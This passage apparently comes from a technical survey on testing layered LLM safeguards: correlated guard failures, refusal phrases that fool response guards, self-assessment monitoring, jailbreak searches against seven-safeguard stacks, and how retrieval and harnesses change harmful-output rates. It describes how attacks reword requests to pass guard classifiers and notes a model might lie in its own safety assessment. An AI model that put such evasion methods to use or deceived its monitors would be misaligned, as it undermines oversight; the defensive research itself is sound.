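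The 23% overlap means that most of the two classifiers' errors differ, but that they still fail together several times as often as they would by chance. Mamba's score on this test implies that it was wrong on roughly 4% of prompts. If the classifiers' errors were unrelated, Mamba would also be wrong on about 4% of the prompts that the other classifier got wrong.

A second classifier that makes different errors from the first helps only if it receives the request. GuardChain saves money by calling Mamba only when its cheaper classifiers have low confidence. On attacks from five collections absent from the training data, the cheaper classifiers labelled 72% as harmless with high confidence, so Mamba never received them. Testers should therefore measure the whole chain as it runs, because the overlap between the classifiers' errors shows only how well the chain could perform at best.

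### Response guards and refusal phrases

A guard that reads the response has a different weakness, which depends on how the model writes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a dataset that developers use to train such guards. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on them could learn that refusal phrases make a response safe, even when it also contains harmful content.

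The researchers took 282 responses that people had labelled as harmful, added each of three refusal sentences in turn, and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. WildGuard, which was trained on this dataset, changed its verdict on 38% of the responses, compared with under 1% when the added sentences were unrelated. With the most damaging of the three refusals added to each response, its recall fell from 67% to about 30%. Two guards trained on data with a wider variety of safe responses changed their verdicts on only 5–6%, hardly more than with unrelated sentences.

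WildGuard was the second-best monitor in Karne's test, where it read requests. How well a guard screens requests is therefore poor evidence of how well it screens responses, and vice versa. A guard's contribution can also change even if the guard itself stays the same. If a developer retrains the model to apologise more before giving partial help, the response guard may start to miss harmful answers that it used to catch. Responses that mix refusal with help do occur in practice, as in Fable 5.1's answer about injecting a drug. However, the study inserted its refusal sentences artificially, so it does not give a rate for ordinary traffic.

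Feng and colleagues removed most of the effect without retraining by switching off the parts of each guard that responded to refusal phrases, which made up between 1% and 9% of the components they examined. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unmodified responses stayed about the same.

### From constitutional classifiers to cascades

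Anthropic's early figures for its own classifiers come closer to measuring what a classifier adds, because they compare the same model with and without classifiers. In January 2025 the company described *constitutional classifiers*, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They checked requests and responses, focusing on chemical, biological and similar weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

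That 95% is far above anything in Karne's table, but the monitors in that table had to cover every kind of harm and saw only the request. The 2025 figures are also out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic combined real-time classifiers with offline monitoring and access controls as part of a wider plan. A more efficient version, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in 2026. Fable 5.1 uses the two-step design of a probe followed by a language model.

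Karne's results suggest both a risk and an advantage in that design. Probes did badly on answered requests, and a request that the probe misses never reaches the second step. But a first step can afford a loose threshold, because the second can clear most of its false alarms. At a 10% false-positive rate, Karne's attention probe missed 93 of the 344 requests instead of 259. (Karne trained it on 3,000 general examples and did not test Anthropic's.)

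When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic had added a classifier against the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Because the jailbreak had already worked, this figure is closer than a general detection rate to the classifier's recall on requests the model would answer, but it covers only one technique.

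The classifiers lowered performance, according to a comparison in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) drawn from Anthropic's own benchmark table. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Training cannot explain the difference because both have the same weights. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

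### When the model assesses its own conversation

The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026 needs no separate classifier, because Claude itself reviews each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, this method caught 78% of a stronger classifier's flags. That figure combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it answered, but Anthropic can calculate recall separately for each group on real traffic because Claude records its own refusals.

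The main advantage is context, because the model has already processed the conversation. This also keeps the extra computation low. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts it at under 2%. It also reports that recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, the models still detected them almost as well.

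Self-assessment did much worse as a live filter. According to 凤凰网, blocking flagged conversations immediately lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so it stopped about a third of otherwise successful attacks. Attackers could see what triggered a block and try again (a later section covers attackers who adapt to several layers). Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and groups the flags by customer each night. This exposed a single API customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

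It is harder to say how much independence remains. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model may reason poorly, but it has not been influenced by the prompt that got the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the same model judges the exchange with that prompt still in its context.

The two judgements can differ, though, because when Claude assesses a conversation it can see its own answer and has a different question to consider. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may answer a request that it would itself call harmful if asked. This inconsistency is a flaw, but self-assessment depends on it, because a model that refused everything it recognised as harmful would have nothing further to report about its own answers. Zhang and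 colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so it adds something to those methods even if it shares many of the model's mistakes.

Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网 notes that it will share its teacher's blind spots. If the classifier that supplied the reference flags has the same blind spots, the 78% leaves out the conversations that both miss, which are the mistakes that matter most here. A better test would use attacks that people have confirmed as successful and give each transcript to three assessors: the model in the original conversation, a fresh copy of the same model that reads the transcript as a document, and a model from another company. Differences between the first two assessors' verdicts would show how much the attacker's prompt still influences the assessment,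 and differences between the second and third would suggest how much the shared weights matter.

Such a test would still assume that the model reports honestly, but a model that deceives the user in its answer could also lie in its assessment. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that no model's arguments can change.

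## Whether layered safeguards fail together under attack

Karne's monitors often missed the same requests, even though nobody had written those requests to evade them. An adaptive attacker looks for such requests, so the combined protection of several safeguards depends on how easily an attacker can find one input that defeats them all.

Developers often estimate how much protection layered safeguards give by multiplying the rates at which attacks get past each layer. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, assumes rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% for four layers, which gives a combined rate of 0.045%. This calculation is right only if the layers fail independently, and *CivicShield* warns that layers which analyse the meaning of a request may fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls layering the field's oldest principle and, for generative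 AI, its least examined, because nobody says how much protection a layer adds.

### The residual of two layers

Suppose two safeguards, layers 1 and 2, receive the same input. Let *b*₁ be 1 if layer 1 fails to stop an attack and 0 if it stops the attack, and define *b*₂ likewise for layer 2. The failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the averages of *b*₁ and *b*₂ over all attacks. An attack gets through only if both layers fail, that is, when *b*₁ × *b*₂ = 1. The *residual*, the attack success rate that remains with all safeguards in place, is therefore the average of that product.

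The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This gives

residual = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If *p*₁ = 0.2 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the square root is 0.12. When the layers fail independently, ρ is zero and the residual is 0.02. With a correlation of 0.5, the residual is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, so four times as many attacks succeed. Adding layer 2 to layer 1 still removes 60% of the successful attacks (from 0.20 to 0.08), but adding layer 1 to layer 2 removes only 20% (from 0.10 to 0.08).

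The correlation in this example cannot reach 1, because the layers fail at different rates. At worst, every attack that beats layer 2 also beats layer 1, which gives a residual of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.67. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the general maximum as √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₂))), where *p*₂ is the smaller failure rate. A low correlation between a strong safeguard and a weak one may therefore be close to its maximum.

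### Lessons from redundant software

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the majority result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a small anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test cases. Six programs never failed and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would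 have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Their conclusion was milder than its reputation. They had concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than multiplying failure probabilities predicts, and explicitly not that it fails. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some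 trios were worse than some single programs.

Littlewood and colleagues also explain a model by Eckhardt and Lee that shows why failures coincide even when teams work entirely separately. The model defines an input's *difficulty* as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs fail together at a rate equal to the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates therefore gives the right answer only if every input is equally difficult.

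Multiplying two safeguards' overall miss rates can underestimate how often both fail, because some attacks are harder for both to catch. Suppose that each safeguard misses 5% of easy attacks and 55% of hard ones, and that one attack in ten is hard. Each then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of attacks get past both, more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

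A developer can reduce this overlap by choosing safeguards that are vulnerable to different attacks. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to programs that teams deliberately write using different methods, and shows that these fail together less often. In theory, the correlation between their failures can be negative.

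Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the idea to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. They use the term *tailored diversity* for making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Suppose one detector misses 2% of type X attacks and 40% of type Y, while its partner misses 40% of type X and 2% of type Y. If their failures are unrelated within each type, only 0.8% of attacks of either type get past both. Under the same assumption, two detectors that each miss 40% of type Y would let through 16% of those attacks. Yet if the two types are equally common, each of these detectors misses 21% of attacks overall, so testing them one at a time would not show which pair is better.

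Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers also control the mix of attacks. The pair with the shared weakness lets through about 8% of attacks when the types are equally common, but 16% when attackers send only type Y.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

An attacker can also write a different prompt for each safeguard, which changes the meaning of a correlation between failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities:

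- **Shared vulnerability of behaviours.** The attacker tries to obtain the same harmful behaviour, such as instructions for a particular crime, past each safeguard separately and may use a new prompt each time. The tester counts how often both attempts succeed.
- **Co-failure on the same input.** Both safeguards receive the same prompt, and the tester counts how often both fail. The residual formula uses this quantity.
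- **Residual of the assembled stack.** The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, in the order in which the product runs them.

Two safeguards can be vulnerable on exactly the same behaviours and still never fail on the same input. For example, a fluent prompt might get past a filter for garbled text and a garbled prompt might get past a guard classifier, but each safeguard would catch the prompt that got past the other. An attacker may also find a single prompt that gets past both safeguards for one behaviour but not for another.

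Neither quantity predicts how many attacks will get past the assembled stack. An attacker may find no prompt that gets past all the safeguards at once, even though each has its own weakness. But an attacker who works against the whole stack can also find prompts that nobody found while attacking its parts. Some safeguards also change the prompt, so later ones receive different inputs from those they were tested on individually.

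### Seven safeguards, tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak. They then repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Vicuna was their main target because testers cannot tell whether safeguards fail together if attacks hardly ever succeed.

The attacks targeted 100 harmful behaviours listed in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The main attack was a *genetic search*, which repeatedly selects and varies the most promising prompts. It adapted to each safeguard in turn. The researchers ran it three times per safeguard from different random starting points, and three times with no safeguard. They also tried an attack in which a language model revises its own prompts after reading the target's replies.

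The table gives the results for Vicuna. Each attack success rate combines 300 attempts, and the last column covers 100 harmless requests on topics that match the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Success of genetic search | Success of attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
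| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Encourages refusals through the system prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
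| Guard classifier | Reads prompts and responses | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. Five of the other six safeguards had no measurable effect. A developer who saw only this column would keep the guard and might drop everything else.

That ranking reverses with the attacker model. It got past the guard 19% of the time with a median of only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so greater effort cannot explain its success. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts failed with the guard in place, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, and a gap of three points is too small to distinguish from chance. The attacker model reworded requests so that the guard classified them as harmless, a weakness Karne also found in other guards. The refusal prompt was useless against the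 genetic search but cut the attacker model's success by about two thirds.

A safeguard's strength thus depends on the attack as well as the model. The same is true of any correlation calculated from its failures.

### Repeated attacks as a control

The genetic search is partly random, so two runs against the same model succeed on somewhat different behaviours. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs against the undefended model and found pairwise correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. No safeguard was present, so these correlations measure only how consistently the attack succeeds on the same behaviours.

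Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard, none had a correlation clearly above the control's. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but the highest was only 0.026 above the control average, and the control's own values differ by as much as 0.094. Without the control, these correlations would seem to show that the safeguards share serious weaknesses. The attacker model produced lower correlations throughout, but again no pair clearly exceeded its control.

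The results do not tie the overlap in failures to any particular pair of safeguards, but they also do not show that the safeguards fail independently, which would require correlations near zero. Most of the overlap seems to come from the behaviours themselves, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Adjusting for how easily each behaviour could be obtained from the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

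The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11. It stopped almost every attack in this test, so its results barely varied and had little chance to correlate with anything. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the guard complements the other safeguards well.

The control also needs more than two runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, and eight of the 21 pairs of safeguards then exceeded it. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, so a few changes between runs had a large effect on the correlation.

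### Sending the same prompt to every safeguard

To measure how often safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model. They then sent every prompt to Vicuna with each safeguard and to Vicuna alone.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on Vicuna's own answers. The correlation is therefore not evidence of a shared blind spot. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Comparing each safeguard with the undefended model shows such cases, because a safeguard that succeeds and fails on almost exactly the same prompts as that model does nothing useful.

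A safeguard can also block many prompts while adding little protection. Around Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its pattern of failures had a correlation of 0.965 with that of the undefended model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed against the undefended model. The distinction between recall on refused requests and recall on answered requests therefore also matters under attack.

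Reusing prompts also helps separate the effect of a safeguard from the quality of the attack. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded 15% of the time with no safeguard and 50% of the time with the perturbation vote, so the vote seemed to make the model much less safe. But 42% of the prompts found by attacking the vote also worked on the undefended model. Most of the increase therefore came from better prompts. Adding the vote raised the success rate of those same prompts from 42% to 53%, a difference that could be chance.

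### What happened when the layers ran together

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack with the genetic search. They compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests, the share of behaviours for which the attack had got past every safeguard individually. They also tested a stack of six layers, because the guard was so effective against this search that it hid the other layers' contributions.

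| Stack | Best single safeguard | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama 2, six without the guard | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The six layers around Vicuna stopped fewer attacks than the separate tests had predicted. They improved on the best single safeguard by seven points instead of the predicted 17. Multiplying the six individual rates would have given a far worse prediction, about 14%, and it also counts Vicuna's own refusals six times. On Llama 2, the six layers did no better than the refusal prompt alone. The differences for the full stacks are too small to interpret.

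Chance could explain much of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. A behaviour drops out of the prediction whenever any one of the six separate searches happens to fail. For two runs against the undefended Vicuna, the residual formula gives 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67, so the method would predict a fall in attack success from 74% to 67% even with no safeguards in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of real safeguards, and in each the measured rate was about seven to nine points above the prediction, roughly the size of this error. None of the pairs was better than its stronger member alone.

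That strengthens the case against combining the results of separate attack tests, even if the safeguards did not interact. A tester who combines them counts attacks that failed by chance as evidence that the stack is safe.

Interactions between the safeguards are a much better explanation for the false refusals, because no random search was involved. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how Vicuna generates its answer, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither caused alone. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, the stack refused 398 of 400 requests (99.5%). The predicted rate was 90%, and Vicuna alone refused 16%.

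Overlap between safeguards reduces false refusals. Based on the separate tests, the seven safeguards together would have refused 81% of harmless requests instead of 60% if their refusals had been independent. A safeguard that makes different mistakes from the others may catch more attacks, but it also blocks harmless requests that the others would have allowed.

### How far these results carry over

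Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat are old models with about seven billion parameters each, far weaker than those in current products. The safeguards were also simple, and their thresholds were adjusted on general instructions instead of each product's real traffic. The 57% and 83% figures therefore don't indicate how a present-day stack would perform. The study also covers only single prompts from one benchmark of harmful behaviours, not long conversations or instructions hidden in documents.

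Its main method works best on weak safeguards, because a safeguard that stops nearly everything leaves too few failures to correlate, as happened with the guard. Companies with the strongest safeguards would learn the least from correlations and would have to rely on attacking the assembled product.

The grading was noisy. The automated grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when given the same response twice. A second grader agreed with it on 78–87% of sampled responses from the main attack. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful where the automated graders had found 402. Using these labels moved the control correlation only from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair without the guard exceeded it. Errors of this size cannot explain the guard's drop from 74% to 3%, but they could change the order of safeguards that differ by a few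 points.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only one order of layers, with lightweight filters first and the safeguards that alter generation last. Another order might leave a different residual. They report results for the whole stack only under the genetic search. The guard almost alone accounts for the 2.3%, and the attacker model largely defeated the guard, so the full stack might have done much worse against the attacker model.

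### What stacking still gains

Even strongly correlated layers can be worth having, because a second layer helps whenever it stops an attack that the first one misses. The six weak safeguards around Vicuna reduced attack success from 74% to 57%, but together they refused 82% of harmless requests, which was too many to justify the gain. The perturbation vote alone reduced attack success to 65% while refusing 20% of harmless requests.

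Stacking also helps a developer who does not know which attack to expect. The guard was strong against the genetic search and the refusal prompt was strong against the attacker model, which is a reason to use both, although their average results might not justify it. Only a direct test would show whether the pair could withstand an attacker who targets both at once.

Layers that work on different principles probably add the most protection. Yang studied safeguards that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may run, but did not test them against an adaptive attacker. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, about the rate expected from independent misses.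 The rules missed far more in an unfamiliar collection about cloud systems and infrastructure, where 53% of dangerous actions got past them. An attacker who knew the rules could also write an action that none of them matched.

Yang also found that improving one safeguard does not always improve the stack as a whole. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

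### A procedure for testing a stack

The study suggests the following procedure for finding out what each layer contributes under attack. If money is short, the fifth step is the one to keep, because researchers have already defeated complete safeguard pipelines.

1. **Choose at least two different kinds of attack.** Record how many prompts each may try per behaviour, and give every configuration the same budget and the same starting prompts.
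2. **Attack the product without the safeguards under test, at least three times.** Calculate the success rate and the correlation between runs. Run the harmless requests as well. If attacks almost never succeed, correlations between safeguards will be unreliable, and the tester should go straight to step 5.
3. **Attack each safeguard separately, also three times.** Compare the correlation between any two safeguards with the control from step 2, and treat a difference smaller than the spread of the control runs as no difference.
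4. **Send all the final prompts to every safeguard and to the undefended product.** Look first at the prompts that work without safeguards, and set aside any safeguard that stops none of them. For the rest, the residual formula shows how much two layers overlap.
5. **Attack the assembled product, then attack it again with each safeguard removed in turn.** The attacker must start afresh each time. The differences are leave-one-out effects under an adaptive attacker.
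6. **Send the harmless requests to the same assembled configurations.** Adding up the false refusals of the separate parts is not a substitute.

A product with seven safeguards must be attacked in 16 configurations: one with no safeguards, seven with a single safeguard, seven with one safeguard removed, and one with all seven. With two kinds of attack, three runs and 100 behaviours, that comes to 9,600 attempts, each of which may involve hundreds of prompts. An assistant with two classifiers around a fixed model has only four configurations, so the total falls to 2,400.

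The tester should report the residual together with the attack, its budget and the configuration, and should interpret a result of zero cautiously. The seven-layer stack around Llama 2 let through none of 300 attempts, which Alotaibi and Ahmed report as no successful attack within the search budget. Because these were three attempts at each of the same 100 behaviours, a cautious claim would be closer to "below 3%" than to "below 1%", and would apply only to that attack.

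## The effect of retrieval and orchestration

Developers add retrieval and a harness mainly to make a product more useful, but both also affect its safety because they determine what the model reads and what happens to its output. A tester can measure these effects in the same way as those of safeguards, and will probably find that some make the product less safe.

### Access, the decision to search, and the documents

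A search tool can affect safety in several ways. The model may answer differently when the tool is available, even if it never searches. It also decides on each request whether to search. If it does, the retrieved documents may supply a harmful answer or change how the model responds. Comparing the product with and without the tool measures only the combined effect.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied the decision to search. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a real page on the subject, which the model could read only by calling the tool. The models called it for 8% to 90% of these requests. When the user asked for a summary of the same page instead, every model called the tool at least 95% of the time, so difficulty using the tool does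 not explain the low rates.

A model that does not search can still give a harmful answer from memory. If *c* is the share of requests for which the model searches, *h*₁ the share of harmful responses after a search and *h*₀ the share without one, then

overall harmful rate = *c* × *h*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *h*₀.

Mistral-7B ran a search for only 7.8% of the harmful requests and gave harmful responses to all of them. It also gave harmful responses to 64.5% of the rest, for an overall rate of 67.2%. Llama-3.1-8B ran a search for 70.3% of the requests and gave harmful responses to 60.1% of those but to none of the rest, for an overall rate of 42.2%. A tester who counted only the harm that followed a search would score Mistral at 7.8% and Llama at 42.2%, and would wrongly conclude that Mistral was safer.

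None of these figures measures the effect of having the tool, because the model might have given some of the harmful answers without it. To measure that effect, a tester also has to send the same requests to the model without the tool.

### What the decision to search depends on

Nawal and colleagues then tested which part of a request affects the decision. They used 147 requests with three separable parts: a topic, an operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a phrase asking for detail (such as "step by step"). A language model wrote seven altered versions of each request so that, with the original, they formed a full factorial design, covering every combination of keeping a part and neutralising or removing it. The web address stayed the same, so only the wording of the request varied.

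Making the operation neutral raised the share of requests that led to a search by 19 percentage points on average. The topic made a difference of 8 points, and the request for detail made a difference of 7. The operation had the largest effect in six of the seven models, ranging from 3 to 40 points, but its effect was slightly negative in Mistral-7B. When requests kept the same page and topic but asked for something protective or educational, six models searched almost every time, so the topic alone did little to prevent searches.

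The 19-point difference shows which part of the request the models respond to. It does not measure harm, since a search is more reasonable once the request no longer contains the harmful operation. The rewriting also changed the vocabulary and sometimes made a request sound less natural, so the meaning of the operation may not explain the whole difference.

Instructions against unsafe searches helped only partly. A safety warning in the system prompt, a more restrictive description of the tool, or both reduced searches on harmful requests by an average of 14 percentage points in the six models with complete results. With both, the models still ran searches on 6% to 72% of the harmful requests.

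### What the documents contribute

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) placed documents directly in the model's input, so the model did not decide whether to search. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of fetched documents.) They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly, meaning that it gave the harmful information.

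| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Llama gave the harmful information more than six times as often when it was in the documents, so in many cases the model had apparently lacked the information. Safety training therefore cannot be credited with stopping all of the 94% of requests that failed in the first column. Training still had some effect. Llama answered 88% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the answer, so trouble extracting answers from documents cannot explain why it answered only 41% of the harmful ones.

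Every model looked safest when given random documents, largely because it replied that the documents did not contain the answer. That protection disappears as soon as the system retrieves something useful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser rightly distinguish such replies from safety refusals.

Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. Three automated classifiers judged whether each response was harmful, and by that measure Qwen gave harmful responses more often with these documents than with none. In one example, it noted that the documents lacked the information and then answered from memory. Phi's rate of harmful responses rose slightly, while the other three models' rates stayed near their original levels or fell.

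A real search system finds the answer only some of the time. Suppose that it does so for a share *g* of harmful requests and returns on-topic documents for the rest. The figures in the table then imply that retrieval leaves the rate of harmful information unchanged when

*g* = (rate with no documents − rate with on-topic documents) / (rate with the answer − rate with on-topic documents).

This gives 26% for Gemma, 10% for Ministral and 6% for Llama. Retrieval lowers the rate below that share and raises it above that share. For Phi and Qwen, retrieval raises the rate at every value of *g*. The calculation assumes that the requests for which the search succeeds are otherwise typical. It still shows why a better search engine can make a product less safe without any change to the model, and that the same document collection can make one model safer and another more dangerous.

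The models in this study are small, and each ran the benchmark once. Wikipedia also contains fairly little harmful material, and a company's own archive could contain much less or much more.

### When safety depends on ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering pretraining data protects a model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. However, they could still use the information when it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool.

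The claim that a model does not know something is therefore about a configuration without retrieval. It may remain true of the weights even if the product no longer has the safety property that the developer inferred from it. Llama's rate rose from 6% to 41% with documents, which suggests how large the difference could be, although nobody had deliberately filtered that model's training data.

To find out what filtering contributes to a product, a tester must compare a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with and without documents that contain the answer. If the two models do equally well with the documents, filtering adds nothing for those requests when the documents are available. If the filtered model still does worse, it may lack background knowledge needed to use the documents. The tester should also try documents that contain only part of the answer, since the filtered model may lack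 the knowledge to supply the rest.

### An average harness effect close to zero

Retrieval changes the text that the model reads, and a harness can do the same while also adding steps of its own. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. The models answered the questions directly and through three harnesses:

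- *ReAct*, in which the model reasons and can use simple tools before it answers;
- a *critic*, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first may revise it;
- *map-reduce*, in which the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and then combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored responses, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

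These percentages understate the importance of the harness. Each response is either safe or unsafe, and when about 74% are safe, the variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance of the four harness averages is only about 0.0009, slightly under 0.5% of that, even though one harness is seven points worse than the rest. The benchmarks explain more because some are much harder than others. Models gave safe direct answers to 91% of the bias questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions. The harness still matters because developers can choose it, whereas they cannot choose which of these problems their system will face.

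Averages also hide opposite effects on individual models. Map-reduce raised the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

### How a harness changed the question

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When map-reduce split a question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras recorded what the model received at each step and found signs of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the steps that answered the smaller questions. Those steps were answering open-ended questions, so the last step, which received the original question with its options, had to match their answers to one of the options.

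To test whether this mattered, Gringras added the options to every step and repeated 200 questions on bias and truthfulness with five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
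| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, most of what looked like a loss of safety came from a change in the question. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.2, and Llama 4 did not improve. The new version also told the model to consider the options, so both the instruction and the options may have helped. A smaller comparison on 50 bias questions supports the same explanation. DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce harness but only 4 with a version from the LangChain toolkit that shows the original question at every step. The name "map-reduce" is therefore too vague to identify a component in a safety claim.

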